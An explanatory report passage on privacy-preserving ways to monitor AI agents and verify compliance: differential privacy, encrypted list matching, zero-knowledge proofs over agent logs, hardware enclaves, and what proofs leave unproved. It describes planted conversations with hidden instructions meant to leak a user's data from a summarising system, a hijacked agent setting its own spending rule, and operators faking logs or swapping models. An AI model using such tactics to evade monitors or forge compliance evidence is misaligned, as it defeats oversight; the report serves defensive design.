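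Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, randomly samples from a very large number of conversations, and has staff read the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's details in advance, and that malicious users already send Claude enormous numbers of messages.

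I think random sampling is the strongest of Anthropic's defences. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the attacker can plant 49,000 conversations to get about 49 into the sample, but the target's conversation has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. If the target has discussed the same illness in 100 conversations, the chance that at least one is included rises to nearly 10%. Sampling gives no protection if a provider analyses every conversation, as it might want to when monitoring agents.

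### One noisy count

Clio depends on models recognising private information. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can change the published result, whatever the record contains. Let *M* be a program that produces a partly random result, and let *x* and *x′* be two sets of records that differ by a single record. The program is differentially private if, for every possible set of results *E*,

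Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*x′*) in *E*] + δ

Here *e* is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. The term δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and it is zero in the following example.

Suppose a provider publishes a daily count of conversations about bankruptcy. The true count is 130, including one from the restaurant owner, so without her it would be 129. With ε = 1, the provider adds a random whole number to the count. That number has a 46% chance of being 0, a 17% chance each of being +1 or −1, 6.3% each for +2 or −2, and 2.3% each for +3 or −3. Each further step away from 0 is about 2.7 times less likely than the one before.

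Suppose the published number is 132. The noise was +2 if her conversation was included and +3 if it wasn't, and the chances of adding those amounts were 6.3% and 2.3%. A supplier who knows about the other 129 conversations, and who had thought it equally likely that she had or hadn't asked about bankruptcy, should now put the probability that she had at 73%. No other published number could make him more certain.

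| ε | Most that a 50% suspicion can rise to | Chance that the published count is exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 46% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The count still shows trends. If bankruptcy questions double to 260, noise of one or two won't hide the change, nor would it hide a campaign of 20,000 fraudulent messages. But if only one user asks how to poison a reservoir, the noise hides that conversation just as well as it hides the restaurant owner's, because the guarantee covers every record, whether or not the user is guilty of anything.

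### What Urania gives up for its guarantee

In *Urania*, Google researchers applied this method to chat summaries (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The system adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it counts each group's members. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most common keywords, so instructions hidden in a planted chat can't reach it.

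Urania's main drawback is that it misses topics. Compared with a simplified copy of Clio, it covered 72% of topics at its weakest privacy setting but only 8% at its strongest, where the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of at least 4, which could in the worst case raise a 50% suspicion to 98%. An AI judge usually preferred Urania's summaries to the ordinary ones, but that means little because both averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when scored separately.

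Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with ε set to 25. That is too high to give a useful privacy guarantee, but the noise still made the attack much less reliable. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, down from 100%.

Urania protects each conversation separately rather than all of a person's conversations together. If the restaurant owner's agent runs 30 sessions about her debts, removing one would hardly change the result, but removing all 30 might. This is a serious weakness when monitoring agents, because they can run many sessions for the same person. A provider could limit the number of sessions it counts per user, but it would then learn less about its heaviest users.

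*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of how people make and edit images with AI, describes Urania among its methods. *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer system with Urania and notes that earlier research mostly published noisy counts for one attribute at a time. Such counts could show how many agents made payments and how many wrote to strangers, but not how many did both.

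### Comparing lists without showing them

The fraudster who opened ten accounts at each of five providers would be hard to find with any of these methods, because the police don't yet have the phone number to send out and a summary wouldn't show which accounts were involved. The providers need to compare their own lists with each other.

Financial institutions can already share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism openly with each other, and Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from some lawsuits when they do. They must register with FinCEN every year and check that the other institution has done so. More than 7,200 were registered in fiscal year 2025, and over 65,480 suspicious activity reports (SARs) mentioned such sharing, about 1.4% of the total.

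FinCEN encouraged banks to share more information on 12 June 2026. Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026) says the guidance clarified when banks could share information about fraud and allowed them to do so in real time. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* says they may share alerts from their monitoring software and any type of personal information, but not suspicious activity reports (SARs). Daniel Stipano, a lawyer and former bank regulator, said in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court had tested whether the legal protection for sharing covers fraud. Under these rules, a false alarm at one bank can count against the customer at another.

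Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. If the lists contain phone numbers, each company adds a secret of its own when scrambling them. With only a public formula, a computer could scramble all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

Suppose a public formula turns a phone number into the code 4. Provider A has the secret number 3, and provider B has 5. Both calculate powers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

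- A calculates 4<sup>3</sup> = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to B. B calculates 18<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 3.
- B calculates 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to A. A calculates 12<sup>3</sup>, which leaves 3.

Both calculations give 3 because the order of the powers doesn't matter. The providers compare the final values and discover that they both have this phone number. Real systems use numbers so large that neither provider can work out the other's phone numbers from the values it receives.

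Each of the five providers could enter only the phone numbers that at least five of its accounts had sent to strangers. The fraudster's number would appear on all five lists, but a real bank's helpline might too, so an employee would still have to check. More elaborate versions can count the accounts that sent each number across all the providers and reveal only the numbers whose total is above a joint limit.

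The providers learn the matches and usually the lengths of one another's lists. They also have to trust one another to enter real data. A dishonest provider could enter a trade union's phone number to find out whether a competitor's customers were campaigning for it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, but limits on the number of entries and outside audits would help, and a zero-knowledge proof might show that an entry followed the rules.

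### Apple's plan to check photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use private set intersection to detect known child abuse images among photos that American users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with an encrypted list derived from child-protection organisations' records. The encryption would hide the result from both the phone and its owner. The phone would upload the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the result.

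Apple would be able to open the vouchers only after about 30 matches from one account. To see how such a limit works, suppose a secret key is the position where a straight line crosses an axis. Anyone with two points on the line can draw it and find the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because infinitely many lines pass through it. Apple planned to use a curve that took about 30 points to determine, with each matching photo supplying one. A person at Apple would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting the user. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

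Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), a group of 14 security researchers, argued against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, mainly because the search runs on people's own devices. A company that scans its own servers can examine only what users send it, but software on a phone could examine anything stored there. Only Apple's policy limited the search to uploaded photos, and a government could order Apple to change it.

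The encryption also hid the list from the people being searched, so they couldn't check whether it contained a political cartoon along with the abuse images. Apple promised to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries, and to refuse government demands for additions. The researchers doubted that a company could keep such promises under legal pressure. They also warned that offenders could alter images to avoid a match and that attackers could make harmless images that matched. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders had extracted its fingerprinting program from existing phones and produced unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Human review should have caught such cases, but Apple's staff would have had to look at an innocent person's photos.

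Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, wrote in a 2023 letter to a campaign group that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He added that searching for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others, including in encrypted messages. Apple had accepted much of its critics' case, even though nobody had broken the encryption.

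An agent that runs on a user's own device would present the same problem. A provider could send it an encrypted list of forbidden actions and learn only about users with many matches, but those users could not find out what was on the list.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order need to check that a customer isn't ordering part of a dangerous virus. SecureDNA, a free service run by a non-profit foundation, uses encrypted matching for this check because the customer's design may be a trade secret, and a public list of every dangerous sequence could help someone build a weapon.

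The DNA company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each one. Several servers, each holding part of a secret key, turn the disguised pieces into codes without seeing the DNA. A database then compares those codes with codes for dangerous sequences and close variants, and reports any matches to the DNA company. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the system on 67 million base pairs, the units of DNA, from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The system can detect dangerous sequences as short as 30 base pairs.

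Users have to trust that the organisations running the key servers won't combine their parts of the key and that the people who compile the list have chosen the right sequences. A DNA company can also decline to use the service. But the service doesn't search anyone's private device, and a match has milder consequences than in Apple's plan. The company asks whether the customer has permission to work with the virus, and a legitimate laboratory can show that it does.

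Agent providers could use a similar system to detect things with a recognisable form, such as known malicious code or stolen passwords. It would be much less useful against fraud, which has no such form.

### Following money between banks

Money launderers often move funds through several banks, each of which sees only part of the route. *Privacy-Preserving Anti-Money Laundering Using Secure Multi-Party Computation* (van Egmond et al., 2024) describes a way to trace these funds without pooling the banks' records. Every account starts with a risk score, based for example on how much of its money arrives as cash. The scores then spread along payments, so an account that receives most of its money from risky accounts gets a higher score. When a payment goes from one bank to another, the banks update the scores under encryption, and each learns only the final scores of its own customers.

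In a test on data from one large Dutch bank, with settings chosen to find 20% of the unusual accounts, spreading the scores raised precision from 15% to 40%. Because the test covered only one bank, it shows the value of following payments but not of combining data from several banks. It also ran without encryption. The encrypted version does essentially the same arithmetic as a calculation on pooled data, so it should flag almost the same accounts, but it takes far more computing.

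Larger trials have used artificial payment data. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported in 2023 that joint analysis in its Project Aurora could find up to three times as much money laundering as banks working alone, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. In 2025 the payment network Swift and 13 banks tested federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own records and sends out only the changes to the model. On ten million artificial transactions, the shared model was twice as good at finding known fraud as one trained on a single bank's data. Both trials compared banks working together with banks working alone, so they give little evidence of how much detection is lost by using privacy methods instead of pooling records. Real launderers would also adapt to detection instead of behaving as the designers of an artificial dataset expect.

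Encryption addresses only some of the objections to joint monitoring. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority warned that a government plan to let banks monitor payments together could lead to mass surveillance by banks. With encrypted scores, a bank wouldn't see its competitors' records, and there would be no central database to steal. But the system would still examine every customer's payments, and someone could get a high score because of payments at a bank she has never used. Her own bank couldn't tell her why, because the encryption would hide the reason from its staff too.

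## How zero-knowledge attestation works and what it costs

Encrypted matching lets several companies compare their records, but a regulator, insurer or shop often only needs to know whether one operator's agent followed certain rules. It could read the agent's activity log, take the operator's word, or ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which is a short file showing that hidden records satisfy a stated rule. Used this way, the proof is a form of attestation, meaning checkable evidence that a stated program ran or that someone followed a stated rule.

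### A proof small enough to do by hand

The prover makes a proof and the verifier checks it. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The paper uses such a proof for sales between agents. Before the buyer pays for the key to an encrypted file, the seller proves that the file contains the document the buyer chose.

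*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives an example with small numbers. An agent has the secret key 7. Its public key is 13, the remainder when 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 is divided by 23. The goal is for the agent to prove that it knows the secret key without revealing it.

1. The agent picks a random number, 3, and sends 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5.
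3. The agent calculates 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it divides by 11 and sends only the remainder, 5.
4. The verifier calculates 2<sup>5</sup>, which leaves 9 after division by 23, and 8 × 13<sup>5</sup>, which also leaves 9. The results match, so it accepts.

The proof is complete because, if the agent knows the key, the two sides match for every challenge. It is sound because someone without the key can prepare an answer to only one of the eleven challenges the verifier might choose. A cheater would succeed one time in eleven here, but real systems use so many possible challenges that guessing almost never works.

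The verifier learns nothing about the key from the conversation, because anyone could write a convincing record of it without the key. For example, an outsider can pick the challenge 2 and the answer 9, then work backwards to a first message of 18. The check passes, since 2<sup>9</sup> and 18 × 13<sup>2</sup> both leave a remainder of 6. A real conversation convinces the verifier only because the verifier chose the challenge after seeing the first message.

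The prover can also make a proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. It puts the statement and its first message through a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable code. It then uses that code as the challenge. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later. If the prover includes an order number in the hash, a thief can't reuse the proof for another order.

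### From 1,000 log entries to one code

Suppose a company operates a purchasing agent for the restaurant owner. Over ten days the agent takes 1,000 actions, such as comparing prices, writing to suppliers and paying them. Her insurer covers the agent's mistakes only if the agent spends less than $500 a day, pays nobody on a blocked list, and acts only under a valid permission. The insurer could check these conditions by reading the full log, but it would also see her suppliers, her prices and her letters about the overdue rent.

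The operator first has to fix the contents of the log, or it could invent a well-behaved one for the occasion. It does this with a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes data without revealing it. For a long list, the usual method is a Merkle tree:

1. The operator adds a long random number to each entry and hashes the result, which gives 1,000 codes of 32 bytes each. Without the random numbers, someone could guess an entry such as "$42 to the fishmonger" and test whether its code was there.
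2. It adds blank entries to bring the list to 1,024, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair. That leaves 512 codes.
3. It repeats this until, after ten rounds, one code is left. This is the root.

The operator sends the root to the insurer. After that, the operator can't edit the log unnoticed, because changing even one cent in one entry would change that entry's code, then the code of its pair, and so on up to the root. The root doesn't prove that the log was true and complete in the first place.

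If the owner contests a payment, the operator can also use the tree to prove to the insurer that the entry was in the log, without revealing the other 999 entries. The operator shows the insurer the entry, its random number and ten other codes (320 bytes in all), and the insurer recalculates the root from them.

### Turning the rules into arithmetic

A proof system handles only additions and multiplications, so someone other than the agent has to write the rules as equations. In Gopalakrishna's design, a governance team signs every rule, because a hijacked agent that could write its own rules would set a uselessly high spending cap and then prove that it had stayed under it.

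For the spending rule, the program adds up each day's payments in cents, subtracts the total from 49,999 and checks that the result isn't negative. The arithmetic inside a proof has no negative numbers. It wraps round like a clock, so −1 becomes an enormous number. The program therefore requires the result to fit into 16 binary digits, which means it must lie between 0 and 65,535. If the agent spent $431.20 on Monday, the result is 49,999 − 43,120 = 6,879, which fits, so Monday passes. If the agent had spent $512, the result would be −1,201, which wraps round to a number far too long to fit. The program has to test each payment in the same way, because otherwise the operator could hide an overspend by including a payment of −$300.

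The insurer sorts the account numbers on the blocked list, builds a Merkle tree from them and publishes the tree's root. For each payee, the program then finds the two neighbouring numbers that the payee's account number falls between. If the agent paid account 5,210 and the list goes straight from 5,107 to 5,340, then 5,210 isn't on it.

Each log entry refers to a permission file that the owner signed, which sets limits like those in a signed delegation. The program checks her signature on each file once, then compares every action with the kind of purchase, the sum and the expiry date she allowed.

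Finally, the program recalculates the root from the 1,000 entries and compares it with the one the insurer holds. Without this step, the operator could prove that a different log follows all three rules.

Many sensible rules can't be written as equations. Gopalakrishna's example is whether a message is appropriate for a client, which calls for judgement.

### Making and checking the proof

The operator runs the program on the log and keeps every intermediate value. The insurer could check these values by running the program itself, but it would need the log. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how many modern proof systems remove that need. The operator encodes the values as a polynomial, an expression such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1 but with perhaps a million terms. The encoding makes two polynomials identical if every step of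 the program is correct.

Two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* can be equal at no more than *d* values of *x*, so the insurer only has to test one random value. With *d* around a million and about 2<sup>255</sup> possible values, a wrong calculation has less than one chance in 2<sup>230</sup> of passing. The operator has to commit to its polynomials before it learns which value will be tested, so it can't adjust them to fit. It also mixes in random numbers so that the polynomials' values at that point reveal nothing about the log.

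The insurer's software then accepts or rejects the proof.

| The insurer learns | The insurer doesn't learn |
|---|---|
| That the committed log satisfies all three rules | What the agent bought, from whom and when |
| Which version of the rules and the blocked list the operator used | Any day's total, or how close it came to $500 |
| Roughly how many entries the log has | Which permissions the owner gave |
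| Who sent the proof and when | What the agent wrote in its messages |

This protection weakens if the insurer can keep asking questions. Asking whether Monday's spending was under $250 halves the possible range, and the next question halves it again, so nine answers are enough to find Monday's total to the nearest dollar. To prevent this, the operator should agree to a fixed set of rules beforehand. Gopalakrishna also warns that the timing of proofs can reveal activity. For example, a burst of checks against a trading limit shows that a firm is trading. If the agent overspent, the operator can't make a valid proof, and the missing proof will lead the insurer to suspect a broken rule, though it can't tell which one or on what day.

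### Proving one fact about a person

Many checks don't need a log. A wine shop may want to know that the agent's owner is over 18, a laboratory supplier that she has a licence, and an AI provider that it hasn't banned her. She can prove such facts with an anonymous credential. An authority signs a file containing, say, her date of birth, and she keeps the file on her phone. The phone then proves that it holds a file with a valid signature and a birth date early enough to make her 18. The shop sees neither the file nor the signature. Each proof contains fresh random numbers, so two shops can't tell from their proofs that they served the same person.

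Gopalakrishna points to a 2024 EU regulation that calls on member states to build privacy-preserving methods such as zero-knowledge proofs into the EU's digital identity wallets. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google reported in December 2024 that a phone could make a proof from a standard digital identity document in about 1.2 seconds, which is fast enough for use at a shop counter.

Proving that someone isn't banned is harder if the provider doesn't know anyone's name. One solution is for a user's phone to hash a secret in her credential together with the provider's name, and prove that it did so correctly. This produces the same tag every time she signs up with that provider, but an unrelated tag at every other provider. The provider can ban the tag, or refuse to open a second account for it.

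With such tags, the fraudster who opened fifty accounts to write to pensioners would have needed fifty credentials, and the provider wouldn't have had to collect anyone's passport. But criminals could still buy or steal credentials. The provider would also have no name to give the police after a serious crime, unless the designers added a way for a court to recover it. People who want anonymous credentials for privacy tend to dislike that addition, for much the same reasons that critics disliked Apple's photo checks.

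### What it costs to prove a rule

Gopalakrishna measured a spending-cap proof on one virtual processor core, about the smallest server one can rent. The software took 6.2 milliseconds to make the proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it, and the proof was 608 bytes long. In the test case, a trading agent showed that a client's order was below a $10 million limit without revealing that it was for $7.35 million. When the order was for $12.5 million, the software produced no proof.

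The timing appears to cover a single range check, but a cap needs two, one to show that the amount isn't negative and one to show that it doesn't exceed the limit. A complete proof probably takes about twice as long, which is still quick enough to run before every payment. Gopalakrishna also combined sixteen larger range checks into one 928-byte proof, which took 173 milliseconds to make and about 14 to check. That would be more than enough for the ten daily totals in the insurer's example.

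*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) tests a proof of permission, in which an agent proves that its plan satisfies a policy while keeping some of its own attributes secret. On an eight-core desktop processor, the proof took 352 milliseconds to make and 309 to check, and was 805 bytes long. These times include starting the software for each run, which probably explains most of the gap with Gopalakrishna's figures. A valid proof shows that the agent had permission for the plan, but it doesn't show that the agent carried out that plan and no other.

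The two tests also used different proof systems, though a large enough quantum computer could break either. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández used Groth16, which needs a one-time setup. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs, so the insurer would want to take part in the setup or know that several independent parties did. Gopalakrishna used Bulletproofs, which needs no such setup.

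Neither test covered a whole log. The hardest part of the purchasing agent's proof would be recalculating the root, which takes about 2,000 hashes. Even a hash function designed for such proofs needs a few hundred equations per hash, so the tree alone would require roughly half a million equations, compared with 531 in the permission test. Proving time is roughly proportional to the number of equations, so the full proof would probably take between a few seconds and a few minutes on an ordinary computer. That is fast enough if the insurer wants a proof every ten days.

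Gopalakrishna notes that the proving times reported for the Aegis Protocol, a 2025 proposal for proving that agents comply with policies, came from a statistical distribution in a simulation rather than from running any cryptography.

### Proving which model produced an output

A provider might want to prove that its best model answered a customer, not a cheaper substitute, or that its approved safety classifier scored a session. It can publish a cryptographic commitment to the model and prove that this model produced a given output from a given input. But the proof has to cover every multiplication inside the model, and a language model performs billions of them for each word. Steps other than addition and multiplication need extra techniques, such as a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

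Scaramuzza and colleagues timed such proofs on a Mac with 48 GB of memory. Their smallest model, which predicts people's income, has 110 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and runs in about five millionths of a second. Proving one of its predictions took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, depending on the software, or roughly 100,000 times as long. Proving a prediction from a credit-scoring model with 7,800 parameters took 0.7 seconds.

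Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested five image-recognition models with between 415,000 and 3.5 million parameters. Each took about 7.8 seconds, although the largest does thirty times as much arithmetic as the smallest. They explain that the software pads every calculation to a fixed size, which was the same for all five models. They ran each model only once, so the result is a poor guide to how long larger models would take. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) reports tens of seconds for a common type of larger image model.

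Gopalakrishna cites a 2024 system that needs about 15 minutes per proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters. If the purchasing agent ran on such a model and the operator proved each of its 1,000 actions separately, one machine would need 250 hours, slightly more than the ten days the agent took to do the work. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, calls the overhead prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and the leading models of 2026 are probably much larger.

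| Statement | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder of an identity document is over 18 | About 1.2 s | – | – | Phone | Frigo and shelat |
| An amount lies within a range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes | One virtual core (2.1 GHz Intel Xeon), 4 GB | Gopalakrishna |
| A plan satisfies a permission policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes | AMD Ryzen 7 7700, 32 GB | Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández |
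| A model with 110 parameters produced an output | 0.4–0.6 s | 0.2–0.3 s | 21–33 KB | Mac, 48 GB | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| A model with 7,800 parameters produced an output | 0.7 s | 0.2 s | 21 KB | Mac, 48 GB | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| A model with 0.4–3.5 million parameters produced an output | 7.7–7.9 s | – | – | Mac, 48 GB | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| A model with 13 billion parameters produced an output | About 15 min | – | – | – | Cited by Gopalakrishna |

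A provider would therefore do better to prove that its monitor ran than what its agent's model did, because a monitor can be small. Even so, if proving the classifier's run on each session took 7.8 seconds, a provider with ten million sessions a day would need about 900 machines working around the clock.

Sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. The provider commits to all its outputs, and the verifier then demands proofs for a few chosen at random. If it picks one in 1,000, a single machine can keep up with the ten million sessions. The chance of catching a provider depends on how often it cheats. If the verifier checks one output in 100 and the provider used a cheaper model for 100 outputs, the verifier has a 63% chance of picking at least one of those. If the provider cheated only once, the chance is 1%. Sampling can therefore help show whether a company routinely cheats, but it is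 nearly useless for finding a single session in which something terrible happened.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also tested sampling, but on only 300 inputs. At a rate of one in 1,000, the average cost of running their credit-scoring model was lower than with no proofs. Presumably the software selected none of the 300 inputs for proof.

### Secure hardware enclaves

For large models, the practical alternative is a secure hardware enclave, a protected part of a chip that hides data from the machine's owner and can sign a statement of which code it runs. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the operating system can't read it, and hashes the program as it loads. Bicakci describes how a remote verifier can check which code is running. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a report containing that number and the program's hash, signed with a key that the verifier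 can trace to the manufacturer. The verifier then checks that the signature is genuine, the hash belongs to a program it has approved, and the random number matches the one it sent, which rules out an old report.

The operator of the purchasing agent could load the insurer's checking program into an enclave and feed it the log. The program would apply the three rules without anyone having to turn them into equations, then sign "all rules kept". The insurer would learn no more than it does from a zero-knowledge proof. The program could also include a language model that judges whether the agent's messages were appropriate, which would take too much computation to be practical in a zero-knowledge proof.

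Bicakci gives the example of a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring guide secret so that applicants don't tailor their writing to the model. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and guide it had announced. The enclave therefore signs a record linking the application, the model, the guide and the score, which an appeals board can check without seeing the guide. Bicakci stresses that this doesn't show that the score was fair.

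Enclaves slow a program down far less than zero-knowledge proofs do. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite earlier tests in which two image-recognition models took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as usual. Part of the delay came from an early Intel design with at most 256 MB of protected memory, which forced the software to keep moving data in and out. Newer hardware can protect whole language models. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's chips by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, most typical requests to a language model ran less than 7% slower in protected mode.

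In exchange, the verifier has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted an Intel chip's signing key using software alone, and Intel issued a fix. In October 2025 another team published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment connected between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail obtained signing keys from a fully updated Intel server. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a program that never ran.

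Chip makers reply that enclaves aren't designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine. That is reasonable for a customer who wants protection from other users of a well-guarded data centre, but much less reassuring for the insurer, because the operator it wants to check may own the server. An enclave on a large cloud company's machine would be better evidence than one on the operator's own, since the operator would need the cloud company's help to cheat.

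The two methods can also work together. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a rule holds for certain data, and an enclave can show which program read the data. Gopalakrishna links the proof to the enclave's report, so that nobody can swap out either one, by putting a hash of the commitment in the report and a hash of the report in the proof. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a stand-in for the hardware. The test shows that the steps fit together, but the stand-in provides no security because anyone can work out its key. Real reports are several kilobytes long, so they would be much larger than the 608-byte proof.

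### Privacy Pools

The closest test of such proofs in finance comes from cryptocurrency. Payments on Ethereum, a large payment network, are public, so a shop that accepts one can look up what else the customer's account has received and spent. Some users hide this history by paying into a common pool, called a mixer, and later withdrawing to a new account. To withdraw from Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer, a user proves in zero knowledge that one of the deposits in a Merkle tree is theirs, without showing which. The proof comes with a tag that prevents them from withdrawing the same deposit twice.

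Mixers hide thieves just as well as they hide honest users. The US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In 2023, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and four co-authors proposed Privacy Pools, a way to separate honest users from thieves. The company 0xbow launched a working version in March 2025.

Suppose a pool holds 100 equal deposits, five of which come from a known theft. Someone publishes a list of the other 95. When an honest user withdraws, she proves that her deposit is in the pool and on the list. An observer learns that her money is one of 95 deposits instead of 100, so she gives up very little privacy. The thief can't make this proof. If every honest user includes it, any withdrawal without it must come from the five stolen deposits. Honest users thus have a reason to prove their innocence even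 if no law requires it, and nobody has to keep a register of who they are.

A lot depends on who writes the list. In the working version, 0xbow screens deposits before adding them, and it can leave out an innocent person or approve money later found to be stolen. The design limits the harm of a false alarm because a user whose deposit isn't on the list can still withdraw it publicly to the account it came from. She loses her privacy but keeps her money, which is a milder penalty than having a bank close her account.

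Adoption was still early in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Foundation Links Default Wallet Privacy to User Security* reported that a software kit for wallet developers had added support for Privacy Pools alongside Tornado Cash and another privacy tool, Railgun. 0xbow named the wallet Ambire as one of the first adopters. These integrations matter because honest users hide among one another, so a pool with few users gives little privacy however good its proofs are.

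American regulators have become more lenient towards mixers. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) treated all mixing as a "primary money laundering concern" and would have made banks and other financial firms record and report transactions that involve it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction the parts of Tornado Cash that run as unchangeable software, because nobody owns them, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March. The people behind mixers still face legal risk. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

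On 5 October 2026, FinCEN (2026) withdrew the mixing proposal, along with another that would have required checks and reports on some payments involving wallets that people control themselves. It cited the administration's "deregulatory agenda" and its wish for rules that suit digital assets. By contrast, from July 2027 the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation is due to bar crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts or accounts that make transactions harder to trace.

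FinCEN's announcement left open whether a proof of clean funds can replace any of a bank's own checks. If the restaurant owner moves money from Privacy Pools into her bank account, the bank can instantly verify that her deposit was on 0xbow's list. It still has to monitor her account, report anything suspicious, and decide for itself how far to trust 0xbow's screening.

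## What a zero-knowledge proof leaves unproved

Suppose the restaurant owner's insurer receives a valid proof for her purchasing agent. The proof shows that, according to the log whose root the insurer holds, on each of the ten days the agent spent less than $500, paid nobody on the blocked list, and acted only under permissions she had signed. The agent may still have done something that the log records wrongly or not at all, or something that the three rules don't cover.

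### A valid proof about a false log

A zero-knowledge proof concerns the value that someone committed to, and nothing ties that value to the system it came from. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such proofs than the time they take to make. For example, the agent may pay a fishmonger $900 while the log shows $90, either because the operator changed the figure to keep the insurance valid or because a bug dropped a zero. The arithmetic in the proof still works, so the insurer's software accepts it.

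One remedy is for the fishmonger to sign for what it received. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) designed Sello, a system in which every service an agent uses signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The operator can't forge a receipt without the service's secret key. Each receipt takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds to make. If the owner gave her receipts to the operator, the operator could extend the proof to show that every payment in the log matches a signed receipt, without revealing which shops had signed.

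Encryption hides what the agent bought, but anyone can see which service signed each receipt, along with a code derived from the agent's permission token. A shop that has seen the token can calculate the code and look up the agent's other receipts. The fishmonger could discover that the same agent had used a pharmacy, unless the agent carried a different token for each shop. Receipts are also useless if the fishmonger takes part in the fraud and signs for $90. Services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera put Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero.

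Logging inside a secure hardware enclave doesn't need the fishmonger's help, because a program there could fetch the payments directly from the owner's bank. But the chip's report shows only which program ran, not whether its data were genuine. Some enclaves have no network connection of their own and reach the bank through the operator's machine, which could supply invented payments. Gopalakrishna has specified, but not yet tested, an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The program that the chip checks would include the means of recognising the real bank, so the operator could block the bank's data but not change them. The insurer would learn nothing extra about the owner, but the enclave would need access to her bank account, so anyone who broke into the enclave could get more than a shopping log.

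The bank or the insurer can also be wrong. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for producing evidence that a firm followed its compliance rules, lists outdated sanctions data and screening mistakes among the risks that remain. If a fraudster opens an account that isn't yet on the blocked list, the agent can pay that account and the operator can still prove that the agent paid nobody on the list.

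Proofs about models have a similar gap. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a company could keep proving things about the model its auditors approved while serving customers a different one. They cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. To rule out such a substitution, the auditors need evidence from the running service, such as an enclave's report or a signed record of every model the service loads.

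### Purchases that never reach the log

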